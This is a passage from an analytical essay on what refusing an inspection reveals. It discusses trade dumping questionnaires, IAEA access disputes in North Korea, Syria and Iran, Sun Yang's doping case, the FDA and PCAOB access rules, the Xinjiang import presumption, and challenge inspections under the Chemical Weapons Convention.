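The first and last go beyond the five conditions in the factory example. Without notice, an innocent party may stay silent because it doesn't realise that anyone expects an answer. Requiring the accuser to produce its own evidence stops it from asking for an inference when it could have proved the point, or from hiding documents that contradict its claim.

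Companies fail to answer trade officials so often that the officials have a standard procedure for it. The officials investigate "dumping", which in trade law means selling goods abroad for less than their price at home, and can impose a duty to offset the difference. To measure that difference, they send exporters long questionnaires and may visit them to check the answers. If an exporter refuses access or withholds necessary information, the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Anti-Dumping Agreement lets officials decide on the "facts available", which can include figures from the domestic companies that complained.

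Suppose exporters' true dumping margins range from 0% to 60%, and officials assign the average, 25%, to every exporter that doesn't answer their questions. An exporter whose margin is 50% will then refuse to answer and halve its duty. Assigning 60% removes that incentive. Valuing the missing stone at the highest price did the same in *Armory*. But officials may then charge 60% to an exporter whose true margin is 10% and who didn't answer because answering would have cost more than its sales were worth.

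Under the WTO agreement, a company that doesn't cooperate may get a worse result than one that does, but officials should treat second-hand information with special care and check it against independent sources where practicable. In a 2014 dispute over the equivalent rule for subsidies, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the facts officials choose must reasonably replace the missing information.

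American law puts more weight on deterrence. If an exporter hasn't cooperated to the best of its ability, officials may choose from the available facts those that count against it. Since 2015 the law has also stated that they needn't estimate what the exporter's margin would have been if it had cooperated. A high duty imposed this way can be a sensible response to non-cooperation, but it is poor evidence of the prices the exporter charged.

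## Nuclear inspections and the presumption of innocence

When a state keeps inspectors out, the IAEA can't substitute a figure from another source, as trade officials can when an answer is missing. Its job is to assure other countries that the state isn't turning nuclear material into weapons, and it can't do that without checking. Governments disagree about how far they may hold the refusal against the state.

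### What a state owes the inspectors

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state must report its nuclear material, supply the designs of its nuclear facilities, and let inspectors check both. The inspectors look for diversion, which means moving material from peaceful uses to weapons.

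Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so they can miss a secret reactor. Some states therefore also adopt the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. Iran signed it in 2003 but has never brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Without the protocol, the IAEA can still request a special inspection if it considers the state's information inadequate.

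*An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, describes the procedure for special inspections. The IAEA consults the state, and inspectors get in if the state agrees. If it doesn't, the dispute can go to arbitration. The agency's 35-country board can also decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators.

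The agreement also covers cases where inspectors never get in. Under Article 19, the board can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The board doesn't need proof of diversion or of a weapons programme. It reports a loss of assurance, and the state bears the consequences under the agreement, just as a factory owner can lose a permit because he won't show that his factory is clean.

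The board can also find a state in non-compliance, meaning that it has breached the agreement. A state that secretly builds a reactor is in breach even if it only wants electricity. Neither finding establishes that the state was trying to build a bomb.

### The dispute over Syria

In November 2008 the IAEA's board discussed whether the agency should stop helping Syria with reactor development. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, opposed stopping and said that "people and countries are innocent until proven guilty".

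Acton and colleagues replied that the presumption of innocence is fair to people but dangerous when applied to states. A state can stop an IAEA investigation by denying access. A criminal suspect can't stop the police that way, because they can get a warrant and force the door.

They proposed that the IAEA escalate in steps:

1. The agency requests a special inspection, which they believed would make its request legally binding.
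2. If Syria refuses, the board finds it in non-compliance.
3. The board refers Syria to the Security Council, but it can delay this or do it "for information purposes only".
4. If Syria then cooperates fully, Council members make clear that they won't impose sanctions, even if the bombed building was a reactor.

The last step matters most because it gives a guilty government a reason to cooperate. Saddam Hussein had apparently stopped believing that cooperation would end the sanctions on Iraq. Syria might not have believed a promise either, because no Security Council member could guarantee what the others, or Israel, would do after a confession.

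Acton and colleagues were right that a state shouldn't be able to avoid every adverse finding by keeping inspectors out. But ElBaradei was discussing whether to withdraw help from a country on suspicion, and his principle is more persuasive there because withdrawing help is closer to a punishment. The board could have continued the help, or suspended it as a precaution, while stating plainly that the agency couldn't vouch for Syria.

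### Objections to a binding request

Arms Control Law denies that a special inspection is binding. The post argues that when a treaty lets an organisation "call upon" a state to act, lawyers understand this as an appeal, not an order, so a state that refuses has breached nothing. The post contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state must allow it unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote that the demand is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty.

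This is a serious objection to finding a state non-compliant based on its refusal alone. It is a weaker objection to reporting the state, because Article 19 requires only that the agency be unable to verify, whether or not the refusal was lawful.

The post also argues, less convincingly, that the IAEA's mandate covers only material that a state has declared. The article it quotes applies to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities and doesn't contain the word "declared". The post's reading would also let a state escape scrutiny by not declaring material.

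Another objection is that the suspicion often comes from the accused state's enemies. If a tip were enough to require an inspection, a rival could use tips to get inspectors into military bases and learn from what they published. The accused state may not see the evidence, as Arms Control Law complained on Iran's behalf in 2013. The IAEA can reduce this risk by insisting on some evidence of its own, much as courts require a case to answer before they infer anything from silence. It had such evidence against Syria, because its inspectors had found particles of processed uranium of a type Syria had not declared.

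Bad intelligence is also a reason to inspect, since a visit may be the quickest way to discredit a false tip. A visit helps the accused state only if its accusers accept a clean result.

The remaining worry is that a formal demand will make matters worse. By 2009 the IAEA had used special inspections only twice. Romania asked for one in 1992 to show that it had abandoned its former dictator's nuclear weapons programme. North Korea refused the other in 1993, and Acton and colleagues say the crisis that followed left the agency hesitant to try again. Reporting a state can also lead it to withdraw access that inspectors already have. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily since 2003 but stopped in February 2006, the month the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council.

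### North Korea

After its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium several times, so it had probably made more than it declared. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared. Waste from them could have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium the country had produced.

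The IAEA asked to inspect both sites in February 1993. North Korea said they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme and refused. In March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions.

The case that North Korea had hidden plutonium rested mainly on the samples. North Korea's refusal of inspection strengthened that case somewhat, but a secretive government might have kept foreigners away from any military site.

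In 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its main reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to measure. Those rods could have shown whether the country had secretly replaced and reprocessed earlier fuel. That October, after a crisis in which the United States considered military action, the two countries agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme. The agreement postponed a full accounting of North Korea's past plutonium production, and it collapsed in 2002 before that accounting took place. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

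The test showed that the fears about North Korea's intentions were justified, but it did not show that the country had been hiding a bomb's worth of plutonium in 1993. North Korea could have made the weapon from the fuel it removed in 1994, which it said it had reprocessed after the freeze ended. It remains uncertain how much plutonium the country had when it turned the inspectors away.

The outcome doesn't clearly favour either side of the dispute about escalation. The demand for a special inspection set off a dangerous crisis and never got inspectors into the two sites. But the crisis led to a freeze that kept the 1994 fuel out of weapons for eight years.

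### Syria

The IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria. In 2011 its board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Syria still kept inspectors away from the three other suspected sites.

Access began to improve only in 2024, when inspectors were able to take samples at the three sites shortly before Assad fell. Shetty (2025) reports that samples from one site contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with an early step in making reactor fuel. The new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted unrestricted access in June 2025.

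In its September 2026 report, the IAEA concluded that all three sites had served the reactor. One was for processing uranium or making fuel, and another stored construction material. The third also stored construction material and was meant for reprocessing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, so the third site's intended use is some of the best evidence that Syria, or its North Korean partners, wanted the plutonium.

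The uranium metal was at another site, which Syria disclosed to the IAEA in July 2026. According to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*, Grossi said inspectors had to knock down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it. Murphy's (2026) *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* reports that 55 of the 73 tonnes they found were already in fuel rods. A special inspection of the three suspected sites in 2009 might therefore have exposed much of the programme and still missed its fuel.

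The allegation against Syria and the suspicion about the sites it kept closed were both correct, but the refusal was only a small part of the evidence. The agency also had the uranium particles, information about Syria's purchases, and intelligence about the building. If it had known only that Syria wouldn't open three military sites, a confident accusation would have been correct only by luck.

In *Syria*, a British statement to the board, Farrey (2026) agreed that Syria should come off the board's regular agenda but asked for further updates on where the nuclear material came from. Assad's officials may have been able to explain its origin in 2008, but it will be harder to establish now.

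### Iran before the strikes

In 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, an Iranian military complex where it suspected Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had been to Parchin twice in 2005, but not to that building. Iran refused for more than three years, while satellite images showed demolition and earth-moving around the building.

American diplomats raised the possibility of a special inspection at Parchin in 2013. Arms Control Law objected that the allegation concerned ordinary explosives, which fell outside the agency's mandate over nuclear material. This objection was stronger for Parchin than for Syria, where the agency suspected a reactor.

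Iran gave way in 2015, as part of the negotiations for its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. Iranian staff took samples under the agency's monitoring, and ElBaradei's successor visited the building. The samples contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. The agency said that its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals, and that the work around the building had seriously undermined verification.

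In its wider assessment that December, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003 and continued some activities later, but that there were no credible signs of such work after 2009. The suspicion of past weapons research was therefore well founded, but what happened in the building at Parchin remained unresolved. The board then closed the file without accepting Iran's account, although Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), cites the closure in Iran's defence in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*.

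The agency later found uranium traces at other sites that Iran had not declared, and spent years asking Iran to explain them. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with that investigation. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, so the finding can't have been based on Iran's later refusal to open the bombed sites.

The IAEA's board had accused Iran of failing to cooperate. Najafi's objection that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material does not address that accusation.

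### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors first lost access because of the war, not because Iran refused it. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025. Grossi called the suspension "inevitable" in a statement that September (IAEA, 2025). But Iran passed a law in July suspending cooperation, and it kept inspectors out of the bombed sites after they were ready to return.

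Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that the agency had reported a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, so the cancellation is not a clear example of pressure ending access.

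The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran says safe access to the damaged facilities is now "materially impossible", and Najafi argues that treaty law lets a state suspend its obligations in such circumstances. The Western powers reply that no technical or nuclear safety reason keeps inspectors out (Farrey 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). This reply doesn't fully answer Iran, because a site can be free of radiation hazards and still be a target.

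Iran's behaviour is a better test of the safety explanation. In June 2026 it admitted inspectors to its nuclear power plant at Bushehr, where it had reported attacks as recently as April, but not to any of its other undamaged facilities. Safety also can't explain why Iran withheld documents. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to use an office in Tehran to examine the design of a new enrichment plant, but months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

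Iran has another reason that fits these facts better. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, reports that Iran fears its enemies would see the inspectors' information and use it to choose new targets. This would explain why Iran withholds papers as well as access, and why it is less worried about Bushehr, whose location is well known. It doesn't explain why inspectors can't visit other well-known sites, such as the research reactor in Tehran.

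Iran can also bargain over inspectors' access. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reports that a deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. If Iran can open the sites in exchange for concessions, keeping them closed is at least partly a choice.

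All these motives make the refusal weak evidence that Iran has diverted uranium. Iran would keep inspectors out if it had moved its uranium to a secret enrichment plant, but it might also do so if the uranium were still in the tunnels where it was before the strikes. If it had lost most of its uranium, it might keep them out so that its enemies would think it could still build a bomb. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. That is mildly reassuring about those facilities, but it is little evidence of what Iran may be doing elsewhere.

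The case for a breach is much stronger. Iran has declared the disputed facilities, so the IAEA doesn't need a special inspection to enter them. In a June 2026 resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the board declared it "essential and urgent" for Iran to report its uranium and give the agency the access it needed to verify it. The board also repeated that the agency couldn't verify that there had been no diversion. Even if the war excuses Iran from admitting inspectors to a damaged tunnel, it is much harder to see how it excuses Iran from giving any account of what was inside.

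On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The four Western powers said they had waited more than a year to give Iran time to put things right. Acton and colleagues had proposed a similar sequence for Syria, with a finding followed by a delayed referral. Iran's case is a poor test of their idea because they wanted to reassure a cooperative state that it would not be punished, and Iran came under attack the day after the finding.

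The referral has had little effect so far. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that when the board met again in November, Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. At the end of that month, Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). It is still not known whether Iran has diverted any uranium.

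### What inspectors can't recover later

Inspectors keep track of nuclear material by measuring what is there, recording what enters and leaves, and using seals and cameras to detect anything that moves between visits. They call the result continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they can measure what is left, but they may not be able to tell what happened to the rest.

Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this. By the agency's measure, the whole stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, at about 44 kg each. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

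Suppose inspectors return and find 390 kg. The missing 51 kg would be enough for one weapon. It could be under rubble, it could have leaked from containers damaged in the bombing, or Iran could have hidden it. Weighing the 390 kg very accurately wouldn't help the inspectors determine which happened.

The problem is worse for equipment. Iran has kept the IAEA out of the workshops that make its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, since February 2021, so the agency can't say how many Iran has. If the workshops opened tomorrow, inspectors could count the centrifuges they were shown, but they would have no independent record of those made over the past five years. A small hidden plant would need both uranium and centrifuges, so the two gaps together are more worrying than either alone.

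Some evidence survives. The remains of Syria's reactor were still there after 19 years, and with enough cooperation inspectors can reconstruct a good deal from old operating records, as they did in South Africa in the early 1990s after it had given up its nuclear weapons. But such reconstruction depends on records kept by the party under suspicion, and on officials who may have died, forgotten or fled. A single step, such as unloading a reactor, can also destroy much of the evidence, as happened in North Korea.

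Refusing inspection also hurts a state that has diverted nothing, because the longer it keeps inspectors out, the harder it becomes to prove that it hasn't diverted anything. Grossi has suggested that Iran start with "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A written inventory would be a useful step. Inspectors couldn't verify it yet, but it would commit Iran to figures before anyone knew what a later inspection would find.

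## Laws that penalise the refusal itself

The IAEA's board still has to decide how to interpret each refusal. Some laws avoid that problem by penalising the lack of access itself. Unlike a court drawing an adverse inference, officials then don't need to work out what an inspection would have found.

The table compares four such rules. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act is the American law behind the dispute over Chinese audits, and the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act restricts imports from Xinjiang, a region in western China.

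| Rule | Trigger | Consequence | Accepted excuse | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Anti-Doping Code | An athlete refuses a test | Usually a four-year ban | A compelling justification | Unclear |
| US drug law | A plant's owner, operator or agent delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection | Nobody may lawfully sell the plant's products | A reasonable explanation | Unclear |
| Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act | A foreign government blocks full inspection of auditors two years running | The companies they audit can't trade on US markets | None | China granted access in 2022 |
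| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act | Goods come from Xinjiang or a blacklisted company | The goods can't enter the US | Strong proof that nobody used forced labour | Thousands of shipments checked, but the effect on forced labour is unclear |

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the fine for dumping solvent is $1 million, and an inspection would detect the dumping 90% of the time. An owner who dumps solvent would lose $900,000 on average by letting the inspector in, so he would rather pay a $100,000 fine for refusing. Letting the inspector in is better for him only if the fine for refusing is above $900,000.

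Innocent owners face the same fine. One might have a secret process that would lose $300,000 of its value if an inspector saw it. If the fine is $100,000, he refuses and pays it. If it is $1 million, he lets the inspector in and loses $300,000. Another innocent owner, who would lose $2 million, refuses in both cases and pays ten times as much under the higher fine. A penalty high enough to deter guilty owners therefore also costs innocent ones more, whether or not they allow the inspection. Managed access reduces this cost by letting owners cover their control panels, which gives them less reason to refuse.

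The size of the penalty also affects what a refusal reveals. All three owners refuse when the fine is $100,000, but only the innocent owner with the $2 million secret refuses when it is $1 million, so in this example a refusal despite the larger fine shows that the owner is not dumping. In practice, anyone who refuses despite a heavy penalty probably has a lot to lose from an inspection, but the reason could be a valuable secret or an offence much worse than the alleged one.

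### Sun Yang's blood sample

Anti-doping rules set the penalty for refusing a test at about the right level to deter dopers from refusing. The usual ban is four years, the same as the standard ban for deliberately taking a steroid. A doping athlete therefore gains little by refusing, and gives up the chance that the test would miss the drug.

On the evening of 4 September 2018, testers went to the home of Sun Yang, a Chinese swimmer with three Olympic gold medals, to collect blood and urine. He gave blood but then questioned the testers' credentials and refused to let them take the blood away. A security guard broke a container with a hammer, and the testers left without a sample.

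The doping panel of FINA, swimming's governing body, found that the testers had not properly followed the protocol and cleared Sun Yang (Infobae, *Sun Yang Is Found Guilty of a Doping Offense*, 2021). The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), whose panel found that the testers had met every requirement (White & Case, *CAS Sun Yang v Wada*) and banned him for eight years in February 2020. A Swiss court set that decision aside after Sun successfully challenged the panel's chair (Infobae, *WADA statement regarding CAS hearing*, 2021).

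A new CAS panel heard the case in 2021. It conceded that the sample collection "was not pristine", in a passage quoted by the South China Morning Post, but found that the flaws didn't justify what Sun had done. According to CAS (2021), the panel thought he had acted recklessly, and it banned him for four years and three months. The first panel's ban was longer because Sun had already served a three-month ban for a violation in 2014, and the old rules required panels to double the standard ban for a second. The rules that took effect in 2021 let the new panel choose a shorter ban.

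Sun's doubts about the testers were not absurd, since one panel had shared them. But he had a much better way to pursue them. As the 2020 panel pointed out, he could have left the intact samples with the testers and still challenged their credentials. He could then have asked for the result to be thrown out if his challenge succeeded, and even if it failed, the samples would have tested negative if he was clean.

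Complying under protest works well for blood samples, because they can stay sealed during the legal dispute. The factory owner could do the same with water samples, by leaving them sealed at a laboratory until a court has ruled on the inspector's credentials. Complying under protest works less well for a military base, because inspectors will still know what they saw even if the objection succeeds.

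A law can penalise a refusal without treating it as evidence of guilt and still encourage the public to infer guilt. The CAS didn't find that Sun had taken a banned drug in 2018. He tested negative shortly before and after the uncompleted test, and the 2020 panel let him keep his results from the 2019 world championships. But the headline on the court's announcement called his breach a "doping offense", which many readers will have taken to mean that he had doped.

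Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) objects that the rules treat athletes as guilty until they prove their innocence, and that the CAS didn't consider whether Sun had any choice, since he may have been innocent but forced to go along with the destruction of the containers. The CAS found that Sun himself took the initiative, which counts against coercion. But athletes often depend on doctors, coaches and officials who can put pressure on them, so coercion should be an excuse if there is good evidence of it. The athlete's word shouldn't be enough, because athletes who were doping could then escape a penalty by having a doctor tell them to refuse.

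### Pure drugs that count as adulterated

If the owner, operator or agent of a drug plant refuses an inspection, US law deems the drugs made there "adulterated", however pure they are. Congress passed this rule in 2012 and extended it to medical devices in 2017, according to the Federal Register. AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* calls the rule a powerful bargaining tool, because companies must give the FDA access or lose the right to sell. Before the rule existed, the FDA had accused companies of keeping investigators out and withholding records.

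The rule also applies to companies that only delay or limit an inspection. Otherwise, a company could show inspectors its clean plants or rooms and keep them out of the one with problems. Such a broad rule needs exceptions for innocent delays, and the FDA's 2022 draft guidance reserved the penalty for unreasonable ones, according to Endpoints News' *What FDA might consider as delaying or denying an inspection*. Officials therefore still have to judge a company's reasons for a delay, though they don't have to judge its drugs.

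It is hard to tell how well the rule works, because a plant that admits inspectors to avoid the penalty looks the same as one that would have admitted them anyway. The penalty may also be difficult to use against the plants that matter most. If a plant is the only maker of an important medicine, banning its products could hurt patients more than the owner, and an owner who knows this has less reason to fear a ban.

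The text the FDA quotes mentions only refusals by the owner, operator or agent, so on its face it does not apply when a plant's own government keeps the inspectors out. By contrast, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act applies only when a foreign government is responsible for the refusal.

### Penalising companies for their government's refusal

American regulators first tried penalising Chinese auditors. After a wave of frauds at Chinese companies listed in the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the companies' auditors for their working papers. The Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks refused. They said handing over the papers could break China's secrecy laws, and that China might then close their firms and imprison their managers. An SEC judge ruled that the refusal still broke American law.

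Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024), in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, describe how this ended. The SEC got the papers only after the Chinese securities regulator allowed the firms to share them. In 2015 the firms agreed to pay $500,000 each, less than an average partner's salary. The SEC did not use its power to bar American-listed companies from hiring these auditors, and Chinese state media reportedly boasted that the firms were "too big to ban". The lenient fines were fair to firms caught between two governments, but they gave China little reason to change its policy.

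The 2020 act threatened Chinese companies' access to American investors. If a foreign government blocks inspections for two years, the SEC has to ban trading in the affected companies' shares. The limit was three years until Congress shortened it in December 2022. China had resisted full inspections for over a decade, but it agreed to them in August 2022, 20 months after the act passed. The PCAOB says the act gave it the leverage to get this agreement. The timing supports this, though we can't tell from one case how China would have responded to other kinds of pressure.

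In 2022 PCAOB inspectors examined eight audits, four at each of two firms. The PCAOB reported that in seven of them, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work on the company's accounts or financial controls. This doesn't mean the accounts were false. The inspectors deliberately chose riskier audits, and the results were normal for a first inspection. China's refusal was therefore poor evidence that its auditors were unusually bad, but it had kept investors from learning about real problems.

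The threat of a trading ban hurt the share prices of Chinese companies before the SEC had banned any of them. *From Wall Street to Hong Kong* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese companies listed only in the United States with those also listed in Hong Kong, whose investors could trade there instead. In the three months after the SEC finalised its rules in December 2021, companies with both listings had returns 8% to 15% higher than those listed only in the United States, depending on the statistical model, but 7% to 10% lower than similar companies listed only in Hong Kong.

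Companies with a Hong Kong listing might have done better for other reasons, such as size. But the gap was still about 13% when Chen and colleagues compared them only with companies that could have listed there but hadn't. A bigger problem is that within about a day of the SEC's decision, the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi announced that it would leave the New York exchange under pressure from Chinese regulators. Some of the fall may therefore reflect investors' fear of the Chinese government.

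The act can also hurt the investors it is meant to protect. In *The Appropriate Legal Process for the Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* (2025), the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation counts 286 Chinese companies still listed in the United States and puts American investors' holdings in such companies at about $620 billion. A mass delisting could trigger sales that lower the value of those shares, and investors who wanted to keep them would have to trade abroad at higher cost.

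Fried and Groswald Ozery expect the act to do American investors more harm than good. They think China is likely to block some inspections again, perhaps because its powerful internet regulator objects to sharing data. They expect only modest benefits even if inspections continue, because auditors miss many frauds and American courts can't reach company insiders in China. Companies now depend more on the Chinese government, since they need its permission to release information and could lose their American listing without that permission.

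Their prediction has not come true so far, and they may underrate the inspections. A study by Phillip Lamoreaux, quoted in PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*, found that inspection access is associated with better audits even in countries with good regulators of their own. But they are right that delisting is a strange way to protect people who already own the shares. A ban on new listings would protect future investors without forcing current ones to sell, though it would put less pressure on China.

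Innocent companies can avoid the penalty by hiring an auditor in a country that allows inspections. *Financial Statement Auditors*, a 2025 speech by a PCAOB board member, reports about 70 new American listings by companies from mainland China that year, most of them with auditors based elsewhere. This option makes the act less unfair but may also weaken it. A foreign auditor still has to check a business in China, and if it does so badly, the company escapes the penalty without giving investors much assurance. The board member said the PCAOB would examine these audits closely.

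American officials now doubt whether inspectors have full access in China. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair spent four days in China in October and watched inspections in Shanghai. *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (Caixin, 2026) adds that the American side called continued full access the key to cooperation. The inspections are therefore continuing, but outsiders know little about what inspectors can see. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation sensibly suggests that the PCAOB publish more about this before anyone considers delisting.

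Under the PCAOB's rules, blocking a single audit could in principle be enough for a finding against all of China, if the obstruction came from a general policy. If that finding lasted two years, it would remove hundreds of companies from American markets. Because the only penalty is so large, regulators may be tempted to overlook a minor breach, and China could exploit this by restricting access a little at a time.

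### Goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, requires customs officials to presume that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list, involve forced labour, whether or not anyone has refused an inspection. Murphy and Tate (2025) report in *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* that Congress passed it after finding credible evidence that the Chinese government was imposing forced labour on people in the region. Suspicion of the goods therefore rested on evidence from outside the factories.

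The lack of credible audits matters when an importer tries to rebut the presumption. A 2021 US government advisory warned that auditors in Xinjiang had reportedly been detained and threatened, that they might have to use government interpreters, and that workers couldn't speak freely. A worker who would be punished for complaining will tell an auditor that she took the job voluntarily, whether or not she did. Her answer therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a thousand such interviews would provide little more evidence than one.

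Enos, of the Hudson Institute think tank, notes that importers need "clear and convincing" evidence to overcome the presumption. A factory in Xinjiang that treats its workers well will struggle to provide it. Importers can more easily show that their goods contain nothing from Xinjiang, but that does not help the factory.

The presumption is harsh on honest factories and on employees who chose to work there. It is easier to defend than a criminal conviction, since the factory loses its American customers but can still sell elsewhere. The alternative is also to let in goods made by forced workers whenever nobody can prove the abuse. The case for it would be much weaker without the evidence Congress had, because a region that merely kept auditors out might have many innocent factories and few guilty ones.

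By August 2025, customs officials had examined more than 16,000 shipments, worth almost $3.7 billion, according to Squire Patton Boggs. These figures show that officials enforce the law, but not how much forced labour it has prevented. A manufacturer can send goods made without Xinjiang materials to the United States and sell the rest to other countries, which gives American shoppers more assurance about what they buy without changing conditions in Xinjiang.

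### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" in another member's territory. This is one of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty, even though the accused state can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

Treaty members have had occasions to demand an inspection. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of making and stockpiling Novichok, the nerve agent used in the attack. Britain asked the treaty's inspectorate to analyse samples from Salisbury, but it didn't demand an inspection in Russia.

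A government has several reasons not to demand an inspection. It has to name a site, which may reveal what its spies know. The accused state may clean the site before inspectors arrive, and a clean result would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. The accused state could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. If it kept the inspectors out, it would face no automatic penalty under the treaty. The other members would have to agree on a response, and under the treaty they would refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

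The right may still have deterred some cheating, since a state can't be sure that nobody will ever use it. But each year without a challenge inspection makes the threat of one less believable and makes the first demand look like a more serious accusation.

Routine inspections avoid this problem because an inspector who visits everyone doesn't need a tip from a rival or any special suspicion, so an innocent party has less reason to take offence. Sun had taken at least 180 drug tests, according to the South China Morning Post, so the testers who came to his home in 2018 weren't accusing him of anything. The PCAOB likewise routinely inspects auditors in more than 50 countries and territories.

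## Judging allegations that monitors were kept from checking

Drug testers and audit regulators can visit everyone on a schedule, but human rights investigators usually need permission from the government they are investigating. If it refuses, they have to rely on its accusers and on whatever they can learn from a distance.

### What a refusal does for the accuser

Suppose a villager says she saw solvent coming out of a hidden pipe, and the factory owner won't let anyone look. The refusal explains why she has no sample from the pipe, so nobody should hold the lack of one against her. It also deprives the owner of his best rebuttal, because an inspector who searched and found no pipe would have shown she was wrong.

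But the owner's refusal doesn't make her a more reliable witness. Her reliability still depends on whether she saw it herself or was repeating a rumour, how close she was, how dark it was, whether she has a grudge against the owner, and whether her earlier reports were accurate.

The villagers can easily count the refusal twice. It may be evidence that the pipe exists, and so that she was right about it. They count it again if they then decide that she must be a reliable witness and become surer of the pipe because a reliable witness reported it.

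A long-standing refusal can make new accusations less credible, because an invented story about a factory that never admits anyone is less likely to be exposed than one about an open factory. In August 2013 a South Korean newspaper reported that a North Korean firing squad had executed the singer Hyon Song-wol. She appeared on North Korean television the following May. An accusation is therefore more credible if the accuser makes a specific claim when an inspection still looks likely, or asks for an inspection that could disprove it.

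Accused governments often argue that a report written without a visit is one-sided. The usual reply is that the government caused the gap in evidence. The UN Human Rights Council resolution *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* described North Korea's refusal to admit investigators as an effort to reduce access to information.

This reply answers the complaint about fairness but not the one about accuracy. A government that turned down every chance to give its side can't reasonably object that nobody heard it. But if investigators could speak only to people who had fled, their evidence may be skewed. It is no less skewed if the government is to blame, so the investigators still have to correct for it.

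### Investigating from outside

Investigators who can't visit usually combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own biases.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with people who left | What they saw and what happened to them | They may have suffered more than people who stayed, and their memories may be old |
| Satellite images | Walls, watchtowers, new buildings, demolition | They don't show what happens indoors, and analysts may see what they expect to see |
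| Leaked documents | Orders and lists that officials meant to keep secret | Leakers choose what to release, and some documents may be forgeries |
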